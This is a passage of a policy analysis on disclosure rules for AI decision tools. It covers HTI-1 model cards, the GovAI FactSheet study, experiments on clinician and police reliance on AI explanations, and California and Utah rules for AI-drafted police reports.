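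There is a little evidence that the information is used. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a guide on governing AI in academic medical centres, makes the source attributes a required item on the checklist for bringing in a clinical AI tool. It also reports that the rule led governance programmes at several major centres to adopt the model card as a standard format. So the rule has had some effect, although a committee can put a document on its checklist and file it unread. Neither Bonta nor Craige gives an example of a hospital that rejected or changed a tool because of a source attribute.

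Support for decision tools can also be mistaken for support for information about them. WEDI, a health data industry group, told ONC that physicians had found decision support valuable, but a doctor can value a sepsis alert without wondering what data trained it.

ONC was probably right about bedside use, but wrong to treat that as evidence that the attributes had no value. Its estimate of benefits depended most on its statement about administrators, which rested entirely on the lack of public evidence. Defenders of the rule had a better theory of who would benefit but few facts to support it. After two years, nobody has shown whether purchasing and safety teams made better decisions with the attributes than without them.

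The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule while still evaluating the details, and said several of the changes would help health care providers as well as developers. Hospitals will still have to replace some of what they are losing. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics, and Bonta argued that this becomes much harder without model cards. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power.

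### What buyers found in the GovAI FactSheet

Even if purchasing teams are the right readers, the document has to contain something they can use. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form written for these readers. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments, created it for agencies to send to vendors during purchasing. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies have used it.

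The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, including privacy officers, IT managers and procurement specialists. They also examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation independently scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. An answer got 1 for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive.

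Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score for intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top score. One vendor's account of its training data was "tens of thousands of images." Most sheets also got the lowest score on governance, and some vendors left that field blank or supplied a broken link.

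Reporting on performance was about as bad. Kuehnert and colleagues give the number of sheets with the lowest score as 22 in one place and 21 in another. They report that 21 sheets had no performance results, and that 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. Others gave a figure but not the data behind it, for example 90 percent accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test. One vendor answered the question about performance with the time its product saved on writing reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were right.

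The interviews help explain these answers. The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable register, which vendors treated as a way to promote their products. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Vendors also worried about legal risk and competitors. Some buyers wanted evidence about training data and bias to judge a tool's quality, but a city finance specialist cared only about how the product solved the problem and didn't want technical detail. The sheets seldom settled questions of quality, so agencies often relied instead on security certificates and similar outside standards, which provide little information about whether a model is biased or suits the job.

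Buyers still found weak answers useful. When a vendor reported managing bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency could then ask what the reviewers did. Buyers and vendors both described the sheet as a way to open a conversation and build trust, and one privacy specialist thought a vendor had answered more openly because it did not expect to be caught out. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such documents work better as a starting point than as an assessment. They partnered with the Coalition's leaders and recruited partly from its members, so the buyers and vendors they studied may have been unusually cooperative.

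The FactSheet is voluntary and mostly public, whereas HTI-1 was compulsory and delivered its information inside the software, so the source attributes may have been fuller. The study still gives a second explanation for low readership, because a purchasing officer who opens three vague sheets has little reason to open a fourth. A regulator who sees only falling readership might blame the readers. An inspector should therefore read a sample of the disclosures, looking for boilerplate in particular, before counting how many people opened them.

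### Counting openings

A useful access log should record the user's job, the tool, the version of the disclosure, and whether the user reached it from an alert, a menu or a training page. Reports that managers see don't need to include names.

The opening rate depends heavily on whether the inspector divides the number of openings by the number of alerts or by the number of nurses. Suppose 200 nurses each see 40 sepsis alerts a week, or 416,000 alerts a year in total, and each nurse opens the disclosure once that year. They have opened it for about 0.05 percent of alerts, which could be reported as staff almost never looking, even though 100 percent of the nurses have opened it. The share of nurses who have opened it is the better guide when the information stays the same from one alert to the next, because nobody needs to reread a description of the training data with every alert.

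The denominator should also leave out people who could not open the page. If only 15 analysts and pharmacists at a hospital can open the source attributes, and 12 of them do, the rate is 80 percent. Dividing the same 12 by the hospital's 2,000 clinicians gives 0.6 percent, which mostly reflects how the hospital set its permissions.

Inspectors need to count disclosure openings separately for first use and routine use, because staff have most to learn from a disclosure when they first use a tool and when the maker changes it. An inspector can calculate what share of staff who started using the tool in the past six months opened the disclosure before, say, their twentieth alert. After an update, the inspector can check what share of existing users opened the updated disclosure within a month. Openings between those points should be close to zero. A sudden rise may mean that the tool has started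 behaving oddly and staff are trying to find out why.

For purchasing teams, the rate is the share of purchases in which someone on the committee opened the disclosure before the contract was signed. If a hospital bought ten predictive tools last year and this happened for seven of them, the rate is seven in ten, regardless of how many people work there.

Logs can undercount or overcount reading. If an analyst opens a model card and projects it for a committee of twelve, or downloads it and emails it to others, the log will show only one opening. Trainers, testers and the developer's engineers inflate the count, as do pages that open automatically when a user clicks something else. A click on a broken link may also count as an opening. For committees, the minutes are a useful second source, especially if they state which facts the members discussed.

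Before interpreting a low count, the inspector also needs to sit down with ten nurses and give each two minutes to find the disclosure for a tool they use. If eight of them can't find it, the count reflects the menu's design and doesn't show whether nurses would value the contents. If they find it easily and say they have never needed it, the case for removing it from their screens is much stronger. The inspector would need a separate experiment to learn whether reading it changes their decisions.

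A drafter can avoid ONC's predicament by requiring the count in the rule itself. Developers would have to log how often staff open the information, by job and version, and hospitals or developers would send the regulator yearly totals. The rule could also set a review date and state in advance what level of use, by which readers, would justify keeping the requirement. This would add a small cost for developers, but both sides would be using the same figures when they argued about the requirement.

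### Choosing the reader before the format

HTI-1 made the same 31 attributes available to people with very different jobs. A drafter can instead ask what decision each reader makes and when, before choosing the length and placement of the disclosure. For a hospital tool such as a sepsis alert, the result might look like this.

| Reader | Decision | When the reader needs the information | Suitable form | What to count |
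|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing committee | Whether to buy the tool | Before signing the contract | Full attributes, in the same order for every vendor | Share of purchases where a member opened it before signing |
| Safety team | Whether to keep, adjust or switch off the tool | After an update or incident | Dated versions with the changes marked | Share of updates and incidents after which the team opened it |
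| Nurse new to the tool | How far to rely on its alerts | In the first few shifts | One page of working knowledge | Share of new users who opened it before their twentieth alert |
| Nurse answering an alert | What to do for this patient | Immediately | A short line beside the alert | Nothing, because there is no page to open |

Craige's proposal for reforming HTI-1 suits the committee and the safety team. He wanted developers to supply the attributes in machine-readable form, with numbered versions, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditation bodies could check them continuously. A safety team could then get an automatic notice when a developer retrained a model or changed its intended use. The nurse would benefit only indirectly, if the safety team acted on the notice.

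Writing separate versions for different readers takes more work than writing one document, and the versions can diverge, as the official and informal accounts of Allegheny County's screening tool did. The drafter can limit this by requiring developers to keep one full record and base every shorter version on it. The hospital would add facts that only it knows, such as the share of alerts on each ward that are false.

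## Testing whether disclosure changes decisions

A nurse may read and understand a disclosure and still treat her patients as before. To test whether the information changes decisions, researchers have to give it to some staff, withhold it from others and compare what both groups do. They have mostly done this with explanations shown beside a single output, and seldom with documents about a whole tool, like those HTI-1 required. Rule drafters can learn a lot from the experiments on explanations but have to allow for that difference.

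### What a good test compares

A good test compares staff who decide without the tool, staff who see only its output, and staff who see the output with the disclosure. Researchers need the group without the tool because a disclosure can lead to better decisions than the output alone but worse decisions than staff would make without the tool.

Every group should also face some cases where the tool is right and some where it is wrong, and the researchers should report results for the two kinds separately. For example, staff making yes-or-no decisions might follow a tool in 80 percent of cases when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, and a disclosure might raise both figures by ten percentage points. Staff would then trust the tool more but be no better at spotting its mistakes. If the tool is right in 80 percent of the test cases, the share of correct decisions rises from 76 to 82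 percent, and the disclosure appears to help. If the tool is right in half of them, the share stays at 70 percent, and the disclosure appears to have no effect.

| Staff follow right advice | Staff follow wrong advice | What the disclosure did |
|---|---|---|
| More often | Less often | Helped staff tell good advice from bad |
| More often | More often | Raised trust in general |
| Less often | Less often | Lowered trust in general |
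| As before | As before | Left decisions unchanged |

Only the top row describes the purpose of most transparency rules. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) calls this goal appropriate reliance, meaning that police officers neither stubbornly reject AI recommendations nor complacently accept them.

A test can also include a fake disclosure. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) replaced an insulin-dosing tool's real explanations in ten cases with false ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. Someone testing a required notice could similarly give one group boilerplate of the same length and layout.

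### Deference, stereotypes and prior judgment

Automation bias occurs when people defer too much to an automated system and ignore contrary information or do not look for it. It can lead staff to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Selective adherence occurs when people follow advice more readily because it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written review and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest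 score never had the worst review, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the review.

Most participants believed the review. Among 605 citizens, 11.5 percent of those shown an algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9 percent of those shown a consultants' score. In a repeat with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent, respectively. Among 1,345 civil servants, they were 4.8 and 8.6 percent, so the civil servants deferred less to the algorithm than to human experts. All participants had read that the score was 95 percent accurate. A high accuracy figure evidently does not guarantee deference, although the experiments can't isolate its effect because everyone saw it.

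The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3 percent of the time if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 percent if she had a Dutch one, regardless of who or what had produced the score. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing her 5.0 percent of the time if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.3 percent if she had a Dutch one.

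The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. If so, news of one algorithm's failure changed behaviour more than most of the explanations that researchers have designed. But nobody assigned the news at random, and its effect was not limited to cases of possible discrimination. Civil servants were also less willing to follow an algorithm's low score for a teacher with a Dutch name, which suggests a general loss of trust.

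Frontline staff also compare advice with what they already believe. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) recruited 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios in total. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept a fleeing suspect, and the officer then chose between them. The researchers had used interviews with other officers to design one location that fit professional intuition and one that went against it. Some recommendations came with a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by the highway.

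Officers' trust in a recommendation was about 0.38 points higher on a seven-point scale when it fitted their intuition (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The explanation raised trust by about 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40), so it may have had no effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

The experiment supports the conclusion that officers resist recommendations they disagree with. Selten and colleagues go further and take this as a sign that officers can correct faulty recommendations. But they did not score either location as right or wrong, so an officer who went against the system may have been correcting it or ignoring good advice. They also left out of their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, because it did not bear on their hypotheses. An officer who already knows that robbers use highways learns very little from an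 explanation that mentions it.

In a later experiment, retired police officers and lay people used a predictive policing system with explanations in text, images or both. According to *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), combining text and images raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the formats led participants to trust the system as much or as little as it deserved.

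### Explanations beside a wrong output

The Dutch civil servants could compare the score with a plain written review, but a radiologist reading a scan has no such second opinion, and wrong advice can then do much more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

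Regulators hoped that explanations would prevent this kind of error. The US Food and Drug Administration had urged developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

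The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

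| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw the heatmap (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left them less accurate than they were without AI. The trial could show this only because it also measured their accuracy without AI.

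One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps gave a clue to this by highlighting bone density and other features outside the lungs. To use the clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, infer that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. Clinicians would not have needed to work out the bias themselves if they had been given a sentence stating that the model overpredicts pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The trial did not test such a sentence, although a transparency rule could easily require one.

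Explanations may add little even when an AI tool is helping. In an experiment summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a visual explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the explanation added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because every surgeon went through the conditions in the same order.

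*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, but it makes it hard to defend a general claim that explanations improve decisions. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

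Time pressure could worsen over-reliance and bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) identified 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of these still found some over-reliance or bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

### Experiments with generative AI

Generative AI can write explanations in fluent prose, which doctors can read more easily than a heatmap but may also find more persuasive. Early trials tested whether access to a chatbot helped at all, not how persuasive its explanations were. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), physicians with a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without one scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Newer assistants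 have helped physicians more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found that live AI assistance raised their accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 percent.

Doctors with general training in AI still follow its mistaken advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

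Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the whole loss fell on the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reported that about 70 percent of participants used them. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm, but it does show that much harm remained after training. A notice that AI can make mistakes gives staff far less information than the course did, so a drafter should not expect much from it.

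*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The other three groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

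Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their argument that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override the model. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4 percent of cases with the reasoning and 30.6 percent with the diagnosis alone. The difference was clearer when the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists accepted 91 to 94 percent of correct diagnoses with the reasoning and 81 to 90 percent without it.

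GPT-4 also got more diagnoses right when prompted to reason in steps (80 percent compared with 75 percent), so radiologists in that group got better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison may be too strict, since it discards the cases where AI support made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning probably did help, more because it led radiologists to accept good advice than because it helped them spot bad advice.

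Radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted a wrong top-ranked diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. A rule that requires only "an explanation" would allow either format.

### When staff know something the tool does not

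The most encouraging evidence about wrong outputs comes from real cases in which staff had no explanation. Because of a technical fault, some inputs to Allegheny County's screening tool were miscalculated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that call screeners had seen with recalculated ones. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

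Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. They had evidently found signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect. When investigators visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case or provided services more than half the time, compared with 15 percent for other investigated reports with similar displayed scores. The visits offer some independent evidence that staff had chosen well, because a recalculated score is still only a prediction.

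Staff were less successful when the fault made scores too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. Some screeners may have been reluctant to override this mark because doing so required a supervisor's approval. Fear of missing an abused child may also have made them quicker to correct a low score than a high one.

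De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the success to the information staff had. Screeners heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still showed the correct family history when the tool did not. They had also learned to do the job before the tool arrived, so newer staff might do worse. The study was retrospective and could not separate these causes or show whether explanations would have helped. The researchers thought displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the original records.

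Disclosure therefore seems most likely to help when staff have information the tool lacks, such as that a father is in jail, and they learn from the disclosure where the tool fails. A radiologist working from the same image as the model has less to add, though a warning that the model fails on a certain type of scanner would still be useful. This hypothesis fits the results, but no experiment described here tests both conditions together.

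A disclosure is more likely to merely raise staff's confidence in a tool when it makes the tool look well built but gives them no reason to doubt a particular output. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that telling clinicians a tool's performance figures increased their trust in it. Another found that showing how certain the AI was improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. Staff may also trust a tool more when they are told nothing about its testing. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) did not tell physicians whether an AI system had been tested, and suggests they may have assumed that it had been and was free of errors, though it did not measure this belief. If they did assume this, telling staff that a tool has not been tested at their hospital may be one of the most useful things a disclosure can do.

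### From explanations to required documents

A required document such as a model card usually stays the same from case to case. It can include facts that an explanation of one output normally omits, such as how often the tool fails for older patients. But the reader has to remember those facts and recognise which patients they apply to.

The disappointing results for explanations therefore suggest that documents meant to improve bedside decisions may not work well either. If clinicians can't use a heatmap on the X-ray in front of them, they will probably make even less use of a general description they read last month. Jackson and colleagues found limited direct support for this. In one study, explanations of a specific decision improved performance more than descriptions of the whole model, and in another they increased agreement with the AI. The inference is weaker for a document that plainly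 states a tool's known faults, because users have to work those out for themselves from a heatmap.

The closest test of giving physicians information about an AI tool is *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine doctors between May 2023 and January 2024. Each doctor read about an imaginary patient and an AI tool called MedAssist, with either more or less information about the tool. The amount of information had no significant effect on doctors' confidence, on how effective they thought the tool was, or on whether they would prescribe a drug or refer the patient.

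The survey did not establish whether those choices were correct, so it can't show whether the information helped doctors judge MedAssist's advice. It also compared more information with less, and an extra paragraph of background can't replace one relevant warning. Still, its findings are consistent with the experiment on Wisconsin's court warnings, in which the warnings changed people's confidence but not their bail decisions. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a general description will have a large effect on decisions in individual cases.

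Neither result can be generalized to purchasing committees and safety teams, who have time to read and decide about the tool itself. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) is more relevant to them. It compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report, with 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public taking part. On average, all three groups finished their task faster with the card and wrote better emails about the system, although some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. The experiment measured how well people communicated what they had read. No study has yet tested whether a committee buys better software when it has a good card.

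### From one reader to all decisions

An experiment usually puts the disclosure in front of every participant. In ordinary work some staff can't reach it and others never open it, so the effect across a whole organisation is smaller:

effect on all decisions = share of decisions the disclosure reaches × share of those where staff have opened it × change among staff who opened it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits office has a tool that makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 1,000 of them wrong. The disclosure is available for 90 percent of decisions, and the caseworker has opened it in 20 percent of those. Caseworkers who have opened it override 50 percent of wrong recommendations instead of 40 percent. The override rate across all wrong recommendations therefore rises by 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, so the office catches 18 more mistakes a year.

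The same caseworkers may also become slightly warier of correct recommendations. If their override rate for those rises by two percentage points, the effect is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0036, or about 32 of the 9,000 correct recommendations. The disclosure would then have caused more rejections of correct recommendations than of incorrect ones. The office might accept that if a wrongly refused benefit did far more harm than an unnecessary check, but it would have to measure both figures to decide.

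A weaker message can have a larger effect if it is better placed. Suppose a one-line warning appears beside every recommendation, caseworkers notice it 80 percent of the time, and noticing it raises their chance of overriding a wrong recommendation by only three percentage points. The overall effect is 1 × 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, a third more than the document achieved. Staff may stop noticing a line they see forty times a day, so the tester should measure the effect again after a few months.

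The formula also assumes that reading the disclosure caused the change among readers. Caseworkers who choose to open a disclosure may already be more careful or more suspicious of the tool, and would have overridden more of its mistakes anyway. An office can avoid this problem by making the disclosure available to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing all decisions in both halves, including those of people who never opened it.

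Such a trial has to be large. With the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent among people who all read the disclosure requires about 390 wrong recommendations in each group. A rise from 40 to 41.8 percent across the whole office requires nearly 12,000 in each group, and more if decisions by the same team tend to be similar. This office has 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, so the trial would take at least 23 years. The office would do better to run a small experiment in which every participant reads the disclosure, then multiply the measured effect by the reach and opening rates from its logs.

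## Getting staff to declare their own use of AI

A log can show that a nurse never opened a model card, but a police report drafted with AI looks like any other if the officer doesn't mention the tool. Disclosure rules therefore rely on staff to volunteer a fact that may make others trust their work less. Police reports provide some of the most detailed evidence, because two US states require a notice of AI use and the maker of the most popular drafting tool has changed its product in response.

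### The duties in California and Utah

SB 524 put the notice and signature duties in section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which requires each law enforcement agency to include them in a policy. The notice must read, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft produced entirely by AI and an audit trail that identifies both who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from.

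Utah acted first, with SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025). The two laws differ in both scope and requirements.

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Notice | Fixed sentence and the name of every program | Any disclaimer that the record contains AI content |
| Officer's statement | Reviewed the contents, and the facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
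| First AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No duty |
| Audit trail | Who used AI, and which footage | No duty |
| Documents | Official reports | Police reports and other law enforcement records |
| Tools | Systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or dictated reports | Any generative AI |

A defense lawyer in Utah can learn that AI contributed to a report but may have no way to find out what it contributed. California's law is weak because it defines AI narrowly. An officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and pastes the result into a report arguably doesn't have to give notice there, because the officer used neither a camera recording nor a dictated report, though Utah would require notice in the same case.

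Utah's law also requires each agency's policy to list the permitted tools and tasks, and to warn that a breach may lead to discipline. The Utah Legislature's 2026 bill *S.B. 205* proposed extending the disclaimer to other AI technology.

### What Draft One kept, before and after

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns audio from an officer's camera into a draft narrative. While California legislators were debating SB 524, the digital rights group EFF used police records and Axon's manuals to investigate how Draft One worked. An officer generated a draft, edited it, signed an acknowledgment and copied the text into the department's own system. When the officer closed the window, the draft disappeared.

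Axon had chosen this design. Its product manager told police that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for them and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's work, whereas a Draft One report combines the officer's work with text from Axon's system. EFF's argument is stronger, because a lawyer can ask an officer to explain a change but can't ask the software why it wrote the original sentence.

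Without drafts, a department could still find its AI-assisted reports by searching for a standard notice in each one, even if no judge ever reads the notice. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require a notice, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find its reports until Axon exported the data from its internal tracking.

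When California's governor signed the bill, EFF predicted that departments would need Axon to change the product, or would have to save drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed the product. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft and lets administrators download it. The guide also describes a usage report covering all of a department's officers, which EFF had not found in the earlier documentation.

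A department can own this software and still break California's law, because much depends on how an administrator sets it up:

- The setting that keeps drafts is off by default. Axon's reason is that agencies may not yet have updated their retention policies, which makes sense in states with no such duty.
- Another setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage behind it. If the report outlives the footage, the department no longer has the draft it was supposed to keep. Axon warns administrators about this.
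- The default footer is Axon's own acknowledgment, which names Draft One but does not contain California's sentence. A department has to enter that sentence itself.
- Officers can delete the footer before submitting the report, although the audit trail still records that they used Draft One.
- An officer who copies text into another records system can take it in pieces of 250 characters, up to half the draft, before having to sign anything.

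The retained draft also doesn't always show where a fact came from, and no setting changes this. Before generating a draft, officers can speak or type extra details, which Draft One works into the narrative. Axon stores the resulting draft but not what the officer typed. If the draft states that a suspect reached into his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording, lawyers can't tell from the draft whether the detail came from the officer or the model. A rule meant to let lawyers trace each fact should require agencies to keep the officer's inputs as well.

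### How departments read the rule

The enacted rule allows the notice in the body of the report, but some departments gave their officers a different version. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told staff in *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (LASD, 2025) to put the notice on each page. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order dated the day before the law took effect, also described a notice on each page.

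San Diego's order refers to reports generated using AI "in a draft, interim, or final form." That phrase comes from an earlier version of the bill, and legislators later removed it (California Legislature, 2025). LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's client note, went further and told agencies to keep all drafts and record who made edits. Another firm's summary, AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, matches the enacted law.

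All these mistakes make the rule seem stricter than it is, so they don't harm defendants. They can still mislead an inspector, who might mark a lawful report as a breach because page three has no footer. They also bring back a burden that the police lobby had fought to remove. The president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California complained that the original bill required agencies to keep and label every AI-generated version. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reports that the association was pleased with the narrower law, but an officer whose department relied on the wrong summary would benefit little from the change.

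In Fresno, police told KVPR before the law took effect that they didn't expect it to be especially burdensome. Draft One already produced a notice on the first page, a signed acknowledgment and an audit trail, and the department was working with Axon on storing first drafts and printing the notice on every page. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025) reports that the bill's author had made a similar argument to legislators, saying that existing products already had footers and audit trails. If software handles most of the disclosure and record-keeping, officers probably spend little extra time complying. But Fresno police were predicting the law's effect, and their department had already bought the tool. Another department might have to change its records system first.

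San Diego issued an order that authorises no generative AI for police reports. It did so because the law requires a policy even from departments that don't use AI, and it told supervisors to read the order out at squad meetings. The order doesn't include the disclosure sentence that a report written with AI must carry. An officer who used a chatbot anyway would have to look up the wording, and would admit to breaking the ban by adding it. A ban may well reduce the use of AI, but it also makes the remaining use harder to detect.

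These documents show what departments told their staff but not how many reports carried the notice, and an inspector can't find that out just by reading reports. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment by criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance, yet they rated those reports as less accurate, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The notice could therefore help supervisors decide which reports to check against the footage, but they can't tell when a notice is missing.

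### What happened when a court read the notice

On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a man accused of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper reported smelling alcohol, finding open containers and seeing all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The trooper's statement ended with a notice that the officer had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, and that the content reflected the officer's own observations.

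Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner at the first hearing, said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause and released the DUI suspect, though the case could still go ahead. Henderson (2026) reported in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the man then failed to appear on 12 November.

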